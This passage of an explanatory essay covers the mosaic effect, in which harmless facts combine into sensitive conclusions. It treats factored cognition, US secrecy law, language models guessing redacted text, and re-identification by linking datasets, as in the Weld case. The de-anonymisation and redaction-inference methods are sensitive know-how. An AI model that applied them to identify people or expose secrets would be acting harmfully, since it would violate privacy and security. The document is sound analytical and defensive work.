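# The mosaic effect: sensitive conclusions from harmless pieces, and whether isolated reasoning steps prevent them

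## What the mosaic effect is and what it means to isolate reasoning steps

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. The term comes from intelligence work, where officials used it to justify withholding records that looked trivial individually, and it later spread to privacy and open-data policy. The effect matters more now that language models can read and compare many documents far faster than a human analyst can. One possible remedy is to divide the reading among many workers, human or machine, giving each only a fragment. Whether this prevents the sensitive conclusion depends on details that a small invented example can illustrate.

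### Four documents and a factory

Suppose a company makes plastic pipe fittings at a single site and has told nobody outside its management that it plans a second. Its files contain four documents.

| Document | Contents | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring notice | Twelve machine operators, starting in September, place of work to be confirmed | Staff turnover |
| Supplier's invoice | Deposit on two moulding presses, delivery in July | Replacement of old machines |
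| Travel booking | Three trips in April by the operations director to Eastmere, where the company has no office | A customer in the town |
| Lease | A building of 8,000 square metres in Eastmere from June; the landlord will install a heavier electricity supply by the end of October | A warehouse |

Anyone who reads all four will suspect a new factory in Eastmere. The lease and the travel booking are for the same town, and the presses arrive after the lease begins and before the operators start work. Each ordinary explanation is plausible, but all four would have to be true at once by coincidence, whereas a new factory accounts for everything. The inference is uncertain, since the company might be moving its old plant, but that would be just as sensitive, and a competitor or a neighbouring landowner would pay for the inference anyway. Such a reader is a *full-context reasoner*, meaning a person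 or model that has all the relevant material in view at once.

Suppose four workers each receive one document and summarise it in a sentence. Each performs an *isolated step*, one part of a divided task, done by a worker or model call that has only its own fragment and instructions. None of the four learns about the factory. A fifth worker then receives their sentences and performs the *combining step*, which joins the outputs of other steps into an answer. If the summaries keep the towns and dates, the fifth worker can infer the factory about as easily as someone who read the original documents, perhaps more easily, because the summaries leave out irrelevant details.

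Suppose instead that a manager wants to know only how much money the documents involve, counting a full year of wages and rent. The four workers return bare figures: £384,000 for the operators, £340,000 for the deposit, £1,200 for the trips and £410,000 for the building. The fifth worker adds them up and reports £1,135,200. The answer is correct and useful, and neither the fifth worker nor the manager has much reason to think of a factory. The protection in this version comes mostly from limiting what the isolated steps may pass on. Splitting the documents was necessary but not sufficient, since the earlier version split them too.

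The same documents also contain a scheduling problem that the company would want someone to notice. The presses arrive in July and the operators start in September, but the heavier electricity supply may not be ready until the end of October. If the presses need that supply, the company could pay twelve operators for two months while they are unable to run the machines. Neither the total of £1,135,200 nor any single document shows this problem. Finding it requires the same comparison of dates that would reveal the factory to a competitor.

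### Harmless in relation to what

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, defined the mosaic effect in its 2013 open-data policy, *M-13-13*. The effect occurs when a dataset that may pose no risk in isolation could, combined with other available information, identify an individual or threaten another important interest such as security. The terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces this definition. Before disclosing potentially sensitive information, agencies had to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". *M-13-13* applies the same reasoning to personal data, because information that identifies nobody today can become identifying whenever someone publishes related information.

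On this view, nobody can tell whether a document is harmless by inspecting it alone. The lease in Eastmere reveals little by itself, but it becomes sensitive once the hiring notice appears, even though its text is the same. The result also depends on the reader's *auxiliary knowledge*, which is what they already know from elsewhere. A local councillor who has heard about an application for a heavier power line to the site may need only the lease to draw the sensitive conclusion.

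The concept is still in official use. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (M-25-05, 2025) replaced the 2013 memorandum. Hannemann's slide presentation *Implementing OMB M‑25‑05 in Wildland Fire* (2026) lists a possible mosaic effect among the risks that agencies weigh before adding a dataset to the public federal catalogue, alongside national security, privacy, confidentiality and intellectual property. The idea has a longer history in secrecy law, and information theory can measure exactly how much a combination reveals beyond its parts, but the everyday definition is enough to describe what isolation is meant to do.

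When the worker is a language model, the material in view is its *context*, the text available to the model during one call (a single request and its reply). Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) uses the word for the information that a user provides, which people used to call the prompt, and describes a model's output as the product of this context and of training on text, audio and video from across the internet. Because of that training, a model that receives only the lease still has a great deal of auxiliary knowledge to draw on.

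An *agent* is a model that works over many calls, searching, opening files and using other tools. Each call's context usually includes the results of earlier calls, so an agent with access to the company's files will tend to become a full-context reasoner unless its designers limit what carries over. Asking a model to work "step by step" within one conversation doesn't isolate the steps either, because the text of each step stays in the context for the next.

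### Factored cognition

The most developed account of reasoning in isolated steps comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, though its project had other aims. Ought used the name *factored cognition* for solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks for workers with little context. In its July progress update, Ought (2018) described these workers as agents "who don't know the big picture".

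Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of short-lived workers could solve, and which it could not solve however large it grew.

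Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* (March 2018) illustrates the mechanism with a multiplication. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two sub-questions, 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. Separate workers answer 1,505,700 and 250,950. The first worker then asks for the sum of these two numbers and 5019, which covers the remaining 1 × 5019, and replies 1,761,669. The workers who handled the sub-questions need not know that anyone was multiplying by 351, but the first worker must know the whole question to choose the sub-questions and combine the answers.

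Ought worked this way for two reasons, neither of which was secrecy. First, it wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, so it needed examples of thinking that a program could learn from. Records of people taking small, explicit actions in narrow contexts would provide them. A program that had learned to imitate these actions could then repeat them on a scale that no group of people could manage. Ought took this plan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The second reason was supervision. Ought's later tutorial for people who build language-model programs, also titled *Factored Cognition*, presents splitting tasks as a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the final result.

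Ought's first prototype, Mosaic, helped users assemble conclusions from trees of questions and answers, so preventing aggregation would have defeated the purpose. The taxonomy also treats the workers' narrow view as a weakness to repair. If every worker acts sensibly on what they can see, but nobody can see the whole, some failures might go unnoticed. The suggested repair is a command that turns the entire tree of work into an object that a worker can inspect piece by piece through further sub-questions.

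Ought's design also uses pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data, such as a long book. A worker can pass the book along without reading it, but can also open the pointer to see what it contains. The design is therefore far from a security barrier. It limits how much each worker has to read, whereas isolation for secrecy would also have to deny workers access, even when they have a good reason to look. The closest thing to a protective use in the taxonomy is a variant in which workers examine material piece by piece because seeing all of it might make a worker malfunction. This idea is related to Christiano's separate proposal on security.

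By July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person did the entire breakdown. The steps weren't fully isolated, because that person remembered the earlier ones. Ought planned a trial with about five participants to learn how much harder the work becomes under "true isolation".

A later experiment gives some idea of what isolated workers miss. Ought (2020) had experts read whole film reviews by Roger Ebert and make either a true or a false claim about each. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims, each with its own quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each assessed a single step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. In the version with subclaims, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works,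 because Ought chose the cut-offs after the fact to keep false acceptances low, and other settings did noticeably worse.

Some of the errors are mosaic effects on a small scale. One review has a paragraph about the indignities its heroine suffers. No single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable, which judges working from a few short quotations can easily miss. In another case, the quotations used the words "kids" and "brats" for a group of activists, which seemed to support the false claim that they were high-school students. Remarks elsewhere in the review contradicted this (one of the activists was a college graduate). Ought describes the pattern as one in which the false claim looks more than 60% likely from a quotation alone, but less than 10% likely from the full text. Fragments can therefore mislead as well as conceal, and the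 worker who has only the lease in Eastmere may report a warehouse with some confidence.

The experiment isolated the judges but not the experts, who had read everything and chose what the judges would see. It therefore tests how well isolated judges can reach a conclusion when someone who already knows it has split it into pieces. It is weaker evidence about whether isolated workers could find a conclusion that nobody had already reached, which is the case that matters for secrecy.

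### Where the pieces can come together

A worker can still combine fragments within a single isolated step. The simplest way is to receive a fragment that is too large, such as a folder containing both the lease and the invoice. A worker can also supply the missing piece from auxiliary knowledge, as the councillor could. Less obviously, the instructions can reveal the secret. A worker who receives the lease with the request to "list anything relevant to the new factory" learns the secret from the request, and whoever wrote the request already knew it.

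Pieces of information naturally come together in the combining step. What can be inferred there depends on what the other steps pass on. Summaries with towns and dates revealed the factory, but four sums of money did not. Designers can restrict these outputs, but each restriction also limits what the system can include in its answers. They could also leave out the combining step and deliver each output separately.

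The people who receive the outputs could still combine them. Someone might ask about the company's hiring, equipment, travel and property on four separate days, receive four harmless answers, and work out the sensitive conclusion from them. Four employees with one answer each could do the same by sharing what they were told. In both cases the system itself has not combined the answers, so an inspection of its individual steps would find nothing wrong. Only a check that compares each new answer with the earlier ones could detect the pattern, and even that would miss whatever the recipients learned from other sources.

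Any proposal to prevent the mosaic effect by isolating reasoning steps should therefore be judged by whether it prevents joining in all of these places or only in the steps the designer controls, and by what useful joining it gives up. In the pipe company's case, a system that never brings the dates together will keep a competitor from learning about the factory, but it will also leave the operators waiting for their electricity.

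## How secrecy law treats harmless facts that are revealing together

Since the 1970s, government lawyers in the United States have used the mosaic effect to argue that records that look harmless should stay secret, and judges have mostly accepted the argument. Critics object that an agency can make this argument about almost any document and that a judge has little to check it against, though they seldom deny that harmless facts can be revealing together.

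### How the courts came to accept the argument

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a former employee of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to publish an exposé of his time there. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction that stopped him from disclosing classified information without the agency's approval. The judges reasoned that the significance of one item often depends on knowledge of many others, so what "may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. By this reasoning judges are usually among the uninformed, so they had a reason to trust the agency's opinion over their own.

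The metaphor of the mosaic appeared in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued officials over surveillance, and the government refused to confirm or deny that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The court accepted the refusal, comparing intelligence gathering in an age of computers to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. On this reasoning, even confirming or denying the interception of one person's messages could help a foreign government work out which communications the agency could reach.

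Most later disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers properly classified information. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges had no power to question whether information had been properly classified. Congress amended the Act the next year so that judges would decide this for themselves and could inspect the documents in private. Judges still deferred heavily to the agencies, as the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (2004) recounts, mainly because they thought they lacked the expertise to second-guess them.

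*Halperin v. CIA* (1980) brought the mosaic argument into FOIA law. The requester wanted the names of private lawyers the CIA had hired and the fees it paid them. A foreign intelligence service might watch the lawyers to learn whom they dealt with, and the size of a bill might indicate the size of a secret operation. The D.C. Circuit let the CIA withhold the information and compared such items to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which can help place other pieces without being important themselves.

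The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters had asked for the names of the institutions and researchers involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold both under a statute that protects intelligence sources. The institutions' names were less sensitive than the researchers', but someone who knew the institution and the research topic might be able to identify the researcher. The Court left it to the CIA's director to judge how serious this risk was.

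### The compilation clause

Congress wrote FOIA, but presidents set most of the rules for classification by executive order. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order required officials to consider the damage an item might do "in the context of other information". Bill Clinton's 1995 order added a more precise clause that lets officials classify a *compilation* of unclassified items because of what the items reveal together. The clause is now section 1.7(e) of Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

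Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that satisfies two conditions:

1. It "meets the standards for classification under this order".
2. It "is not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

Under the first condition, the relationship must concern one of the subjects the order lists, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and an official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, not just embarrass an agency. The second condition excludes anything a reader could learn from one item alone. Suppose the four documents about Eastmere belonged to an army laboratory and the location of its new site were a military secret. An official could classify a file containing all four, because it takes several of them to reveal the site. If the lease alone described the laboratory's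 plans, the official would have to classify the lease itself.

The Department of Justice treats "mosaic" and "compilation" as two names for one approach, but they call for different evidence. With a compilation, an official can lay the items side by side and check whether they reveal the relationship. In cases such as *Halperin*, the agency withholds a single item because of other pieces that somebody may already have, and neither the agency nor the judge can lay those pieces on the table. (Nuclear weapons information has a statute of its own, which the government invoked in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine with an article on the hydrogen bomb.)

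The order was still in force in December 2025, when the Congressional Research Service (2025) cited it as the source of the rules for automatic declassification. A president can amend or replace it without Congress's approval.

### Operation Mosaic

The judges in these cases relied on officials' predictions about what an adversary could piece together. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tested this at least once. William Webster, then its director, described the test in a 1982 article, in a passage that the historian Ryan Shapiro quoted in his complaint in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2016), a lawsuit to obtain the FBI's records on the subject.

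For the test, which Webster called Operation Mosaic, the FBI reviewed material it had already released under FOIA. Its staff had applied the exemptions and thought what remained was safe. The reviewers found that combining this material with records released at a different time, or with the requester's personal knowledge, "could reveal clues" to the identity of FBI sources or the extent of an investigation. Webster added that the analysts who prepare releases cannot know what information each requester has. He thought the problem was probably greatest in work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

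This is better evidence than a hypothetical example because the FBI used real files and its own standard of safety, but it is still thin. Webster's description doesn't include the number of files or successful inferences, and a clue to a source's identity may not be enough to identify the source. An FBI employee who knows the case will also recognise clues that an outsider would miss. The FBI had an interest in the result, too. Shapiro's complaint describes the operation as a research and public relations effort to win legal limits on FOIA after the 1974 amendments. That is a litigant's account, but Webster was certainly arguing that the Act caused the FBI difficulties.

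Nobody outside the FBI seems to have seen the results. Gradecki (2016) requested the records under FOIA in *Operation Mosaic*, stating that the FBI had never made any details public. The FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. In *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the FBI did not dispute Webster's article. It searched for records on the operation and found one, which it had already given to Shapiro as part of the file that contained the article.

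The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal, *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, on 20 December 2019. The judges retold Webster's account and noted that he had quoted the jigsaw passage from *Halperin*, but only as background to a dispute about how well the FBI had searched. A search for "Operation Mosaic" had found five files. Two concerned human trafficking and contained "Mosaic" as part of a business name. The FBI said only that the other three held counterintelligence and organised crime information, the two fields that Webster had singled out. The judges wanted a better explanation of why those three were irrelevant, so they reversed the lower court on this point and sent the case back. They did not decide whether the mosaic theory was sound or whether the FBI's test had supported it.

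### Whether the theory justifies withholding

The legal scholar David Pozen made the best-known case against the courts' treatment of the mosaic theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepts that facts can reveal more together than separately, since intelligence analysts routinely combine items that are of little use individually. But if the harm from releasing a record depends on what else the reader has, an agency that refuses a request on this ground is predicting what an unidentified reader could learn by combining the record with other unidentified information.

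Pozen argues that nobody can disprove such a prediction. If the agency withholds the record, no one will learn whether releasing it would have done harm. If it released similar records earlier and nothing happened, it can reply that a crucial piece was still missing. The argument also has no natural limit, since any record might be the missing piece, and an agency can use it to hide a blunder as easily as to protect a source. Yet FOIA places the burden of justification on the agency and expects judges to check its reasons. Pozen found that in more than thirty years only one court had rejected an agency's mosaic defence in a FOIA case. He wrote that speculative mosaic claims, unfalsifiable in theory, "have proven unimpeachable" in practice. He did not ask judges to give up the theory, but he wanted them to examine these claims more closely.

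The charge of unfalsifiability fits mosaic claims as agencies usually present them, but some could be tested. An agency could do what the FBI did, but more carefully. It could show the released records to people who don't know the secret, with and without the disputed record, and compare what they infer. If the disputed record helped them infer the secret, a judge would have something definite to weigh, though a failure to infer it wouldn't prove the record safe, since another reader might know more. The number of rejected claims is also less informative than it seems, because some of the claims that judges accepted may have been sound.

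Some mosaic claims are specific enough to follow step by step. FOIA Advisor (2017) reported a ruling by Judge Randolph Moss on the notes that the FBI makes while processing FOIA requests. He let the FBI withhold them case by case where a savvy requester could combine them into a revealing mosaic. According to Justia's summary of *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, the ruling covered notes on 42 requests that the FBI had answered with "no records." FOIA lets the FBI treat certain counterintelligence and terrorism files as outside the Act when their very existence is classified, so the FBI may give that answer even when records exist. If the FBI released its notes whenever it truly had no records and refused otherwise, a refusal would reveal that a hidden file exists. A judge can assess this argument without knowing what information any particular adversary has, because the revealing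 pieces are all the FBI's own replies.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates the theory as description from the theory as argument. The description, that harmless facts can be revealing together, is uncontroversial. Governments usually use the theory to argue for withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves. To justify any of these, one would also have to know how likely someone is to combine the facts, how much damage that would do, and what the public would lose. Governments can use the same description to argue for both releasing less and collecting more, and Jaffer has called the result "a concentration of information in government hands".

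The government replies that judges are badly placed to estimate the likelihood or the damage because they don't know what an adversary already holds, while intelligence officials see "the whole picture", a phrase courts often repeat. In an example given by the Department of Justice, a judge considering a request for CIA budget figures deferred to the agency's view that the figures, combined with what was already public, would tell adversaries too much about trends. This argument has some force when the agency studies the adversary in question. It has less when the agency knows no more than the judge, and Webster admitted that the FBI's analysts could not know what a requester possessed.

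An agency that doesn't know what others know can also end up protecting something that is no longer secret. In *Weatherhead v. United States*, which was not a mosaic case, the State Department withheld a letter from the British Home Office. An appeals court voted two to one not to defer to the department, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The requester then revealed that he already had a later letter from a British consul on the same subject. Britain stopped insisting on confidentiality, and the U.S. government released the Home Office letter. The Supreme Court then nullified the appeals court's decision, so it is not a precedent against deference.

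After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained hundreds of people, and civil liberties groups used FOIA to ask who they were. A district judge ordered the release of the names. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about the government's evidence and reversed the order by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a complete list would give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation, showing them which of their members the government had found and which it had missed. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but he thought its explanation was vague and did not distinguish between detainees with links to terrorism and those without. He also thought the majority had filled the gaps with its own assumptions.

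The disagreement was more about how much an agency must show than about the mosaic effect. A complete list reveals more than a single name because it also shows who is missing. That is a stronger reason to withhold the list than to withhold the name of a man the government has already cleared. Two other appeals courts split similarly in 2002 over closed immigration hearings for detainees. The Third Circuit upheld the closure in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts the judges' reasoning that even what went unmentioned at a hearing could reveal to terrorists what investigators had yet to discover. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit objected that such reasoning had no obvious limit and said the government should justify closing hearings case by case.

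Defendants and privacy advocates have used the same idea against the state. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts unreasonable searches, but a police officer who sees a car on a public road has not conducted a search. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that tracking a car by satellite for 28 days was a search, because the whole sequence of movements revealed far more about the driver than any single trip. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that the police had physically attached a device to the car, but five justices supported some version of the cumulative view. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining a suspect's past locations from his phone company was a search, because the records gave a detailed account of his movements. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked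 how courts can tell when a mosaic has formed, and commentary in Just Security describes this as a hard question but no reason to abandon the approach. Judges in these cases don't have to guess what the pieces are, as they do in FOIA disputes, because the police have already collected them.

### Need-to-know and compartments

FOIA law deals with readers outside the government, while the *need-to-know* rule is the equivalent of an isolated reasoning step for those inside. Under the 2009 executive order, an official with a security clearance may read classified information only if someone in the executive branch has also determined that the official needs that particular information for an authorised task. *Compartmentation* extends this principle by dividing sensitive work into closed groups, each with its own list of admitted people. One group might test an engine without learning which aircraft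 it is for, while another designs the camera that the aircraft will carry.

A disloyal employee can then betray only what is in their own compartment and what they can infer from it. A few managers can see into several compartments and combine the information. Compartmentation therefore limits how many people see the whole picture, but someone must see it to direct the work. The courts' deference also assumes that some officials do.

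Agencies enforce the divisions with locked rooms, separate networks and lists of people allowed access. This differs from factored cognition as Ought designed it, where a worker could open a pointer and read the content it referred to. People still carry information across the barriers. The engineer who tests the engine may remember an earlier project, recognise the delivery address on a crate or have lunch with the camera's designer. Agencies therefore also need rules about conversation and penalties for breaking them, and they accept that some analysts will miss useful connections.

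### What language models change for declassification

The older cases assumed that an adversary had few analysts skilled enough to find the relevant releases, read them and notice a connection. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, argues that language models ease this limit for adversaries while also helping governments to release more. Klein formerly chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees the intelligence agencies.

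Governments need help from models because the number of classified records due for review is growing quickly. US rules require a review after 25 years, and Bill Clinton's presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital information while Barack Obama's holds 250. The State Department now largely automates its review of old diplomatic cables, using models trained on its reviewers' past decisions. Its system had reviewed more than 450,000 cables by the time of Klein's article. Few people expect models to replace human reviewers altogether, because a mistake could expose an informant.

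An adversary could use similar models to guess the words behind a redaction from the surrounding text and the size of the black box. It could also use them to search a whole body of releases for patterns that no single document reveals, such as a habit of using certain adjectives for one secret technology. This second use is the mosaic effect in its usual sense. Klein notes that an adversary could train such a model on leaked and stolen documents as well as official releases. The most valuable material would be pairs of redacted and complete versions of the same document, because they would let the model learn from correct answers.

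Klein reports no test of how often such guesses would be right. He reasons from how language models work and the material available to train them, and he expects that most guesses might be wrong but a few good ones would justify the effort. That depends on whether the adversary can tell which are good. Klein relies on expert analysts to discard the rest, but an analyst often has no independent way to check a guess about a secret. A model that produces ten plausible readings of a redaction may not help the analyst much. It would be more useful where the guess points to something the analyst can look for, such as a building or a shipment.

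Some remedies change the form of a release. Two Canadian oversight bodies replace sensitive passages in their reports with short descriptions in square brackets, such as "a specific document", so that readers can't infer anything from the length of a gap. This works only for new documents, and readers have to trust that the description is fair. Klein would therefore have a report's writers draft the bracketed text, with security reviewers checking only that it is unclassified. He also considers releasing much less, or releasing summaries instead of documents, but thinks a drastic cut in transparency would damage public trust in the agencies too much.

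The proposal most relevant to the legal dispute is Klein's suggestion that agencies use language models to test releases before publishing them. The models would try to infer the redacted text, or secrets that emerge only from many releases combined. This would amount to a repeatable Operation Mosaic. If an agency kept the results, it could show a judge in private which records it had combined and what the model had inferred, which is the kind of detail Tatel found lacking in the detainees' case. The test would still depend on a guess about what else the adversary knows, because a model trained on stolen files may infer secrets that the agency's own model cannot. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a later model may infer more from documents that the agency can no longer take back.

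The formal rules have changed less than the technology. In 2024 the Biden administration planned to revise the orders on classified information by the end of the year, though Klein could not tell whether the revision would deal with adversaries' language models. But the 2009 order, with its compilation clause, was still the basis for declassification in December 2025. Political decisions can also bypass careful review. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump gave the acting director of national intelligence permission to declassify whatever he wants, and that a former official warned that careless use of this power could expose cyber exploits, harm foreign relationships and get people killed. Someone would still need to compare records declassified this way with what is already public, because foreign intelligence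 services can now use a language model to do so within hours.

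## When a combination reveals more than its parts

Whether isolated reasoning steps prevent the mosaic effect depends on how the facts combine, which can happen in at least three ways. In *narrowing*, several facts each shorten the list of possibilities until few remain. In *linking*, two records share a detail, such as a date of birth, that connects them. In *synergy*, the secret lies entirely in the relation between two facts, so neither reveals anything about it alone.

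### Narrowing a list of candidates

Suppose a resident of a city of 1,000,000 people reveals in an anonymous letter that they are a nurse, have twins and moved to the city last year. Each fact alone leaves thousands of candidates.

| Fact | Frequency | Candidates left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a nurse | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 5.64 |
| Has twins | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 7.64 |
| Moved to the city last year | 1 in 60 | about 16,667 | 5.91 |
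| All three, if independent | 1 in 600,000 | about 1.7 | 19.19 |

The last column expresses the same thing in bits. An answer that halves the number of equally likely candidates provides one bit, so a fact true of 1 person in 50 provides log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. Picking one person out of 1,000,000 takes 19.93 bits. If the three facts are independent, so that nurses are no more likely than other residents to have twins or to have moved, their bits add up to 19.19. The remaining 0.74 bits correspond to the 1.7 candidates in the last row.

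The figure of 1.7 is the average number of such people in a city of this size. The writer is certainly one of them, so a search would find about 1.7 others on average, and picking a match at random would identify the writer about half the time. One more independent fact, true of 1 person in 30, would raise this to about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the facts are independent. If the city's hospital had been recruiting, and half of last year's arrivals were nurses, about 42 candidates would remain instead of 1.7. Dependence can also make a combination rarer than its parts suggest. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes a Chicago postal code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A birth date in 1954 is unremarkable in most of the city but nearly identifies someone there.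 She concludes that the frequency of a combination can't generally be predicted from the frequencies of its parts, so somebody has to check the combination itself against the whole population, which a worker who sees only one fragment can't do.

*Mutual information* extends this way of measuring to any two quantities. It is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For a secret S and an output O, it is written I(S; O). It is a common measure of *leakage*, what an observer can infer about protected information from the outputs they are allowed to see.

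Averages can be misleading because they can hide rare but large leaks. Learning whether a random resident is a nurse provides only 0.14 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no, but a yes provides 5.64 bits. A system that published a resident's full identity in one case in 1,000, and nothing otherwise, would leak only 0.02 bits on average.

### Linking two tables

Narrowing usually leaves some doubt about who or what the facts describe. Linking can reveal a complete sensitive fact because it joins a record in one table to a record in another. In Sweeney's example, one table is hospital data with diagnoses, procedures and medications but no names. The other is the list of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for $20. Both include ZIP code, date of birth and sex. When a combination of these three matches exactly one person in each table, linking the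 two records attaches a name to the diagnosis.

A set of details that can single someone out in this way is called a *quasi-identifier*. The voter list allowed for about 365,000 combinations of sex, postal code and birth date but held only 54,805 voters, so most combinations belonged to nobody and many belonged to one person. Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 census to estimate that the three details were likely to be unique for 87% of the US population. The share fell to 53% with the town in place of the postal code, and to 18% with the county. Golle repeated the estimate with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and found 63% instead of 87%.

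To match a record to a person with confidence, an intruder needs the record to be unique and also needs a list of everyone who might match it. The most famous case of linking shows why. In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's insurance commission had given researchers hospital records with the names removed, and Sweeney, then a graduate student, found Weld's. In the usual telling, six people on the Cambridge voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postal code.

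Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, writes of the voter list that "it was not necessary and, more importantly, it was not sufficient". The list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so another man with Weld's birthday could have lived nearby without registering to vote. Assuming that the postal code had 174 men of Weld's age, as it did in the 2000 census, the chance that none of the others had his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. The match was certain because newspapers had reported the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza, and anyone could compare these with the record.

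He also thinks the case was unusual, since few patients collapse in front of television cameras. He estimates that about 29% of Cambridge residents were open to this kind of attack, and only if they also appeared in the hospital data. These are fair corrections to the claim that linking is easy and certain. But the case is still an example of linking, because the news reports served as a second table that could be matched to the hospital data by hospital and date. A 62% chance of being right could also be enough for an insurer or a journalist who only wants to know where to look next.

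A later test measured how often such matches are correct. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reported that Sweeney's team reviewed 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their postal code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of these people, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. Incomplete lists therefore protected many people by leaving them out, as Barth-Jones would expect, but produced few false matches.

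Linking relies on a shared detail, so it is the mechanism that designers of a divided task can most easily disrupt. The lease and the travel booking in the pipe company's files both mention Eastmere. If each worker replaced the town's name with a different code, the combining step could no longer use it to connect the building with the trips. The dates might still suggest a connection, which would be an example of narrowing.

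### Synergy

Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the secret is whether they landed differently. If heads is 0 and tails is 1, the secret is the *exclusive-or* of the two results, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Someone who sees only one coin still thinks the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the other coin could have landed either way. Each coin alone therefore provides zero bits of information about the secret, while both together provide the one bit needed to determine it.

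A censor can object to a single fact that narrows the candidates too much, but would have no reason to object to either coin, because a reader learns nothing about the secret from one coin alone.

Cryptographers create this situation deliberately. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it but any k − 1 reveal nothing. When k = 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the randomly chosen slope is 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The pieces are the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Someone with the first two pieces can find the slope, since 0 − 8 = −8, which is equivalent to 3, and then subtract it from the first piece to get the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. For someone with only the first piece, each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through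 it. Since the slope was random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

For larger k, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. In one of his examples, a company lets any three of its executives sign cheques together, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices. The guarantee holds however clever or patient an opponent is, but it fails completely once someone gathers k pieces.

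Ordinary documents rarely divide a secret so perfectly, but something similar happens whenever the question is whether two things match. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. Knowing both types settles the question. The pipe company's scheduling problem is partly like this, because whether the presses will stand idle depends on the gap between two dates in different documents.

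Chu and Shen tested language models on 60 invented pairs of orders and products, each with a connector type, a capacity and a temperature. When a program combined the agents' separate probabilities by the appropriate statistical rule, it answered 44 of the 60 correctly. When a model received the specifications themselves, it answered all 60 correctly. The result was the same for three models, and two of them had reported their probabilities exactly, so the loss came from the form of the reports rather than poor reasoning. This is encouraging if the goal is secrecy, because workers who pass on only their own conclusions can leave out synergistic information entirely. However, the customer then can't reliably tell whether the right connector has arrived.

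Most real combinations mix synergy with overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate them. They divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts:

- what only the first source provides;
- what only the second provides;
- what either provides (redundancy);
- what only the two together provide (synergy).

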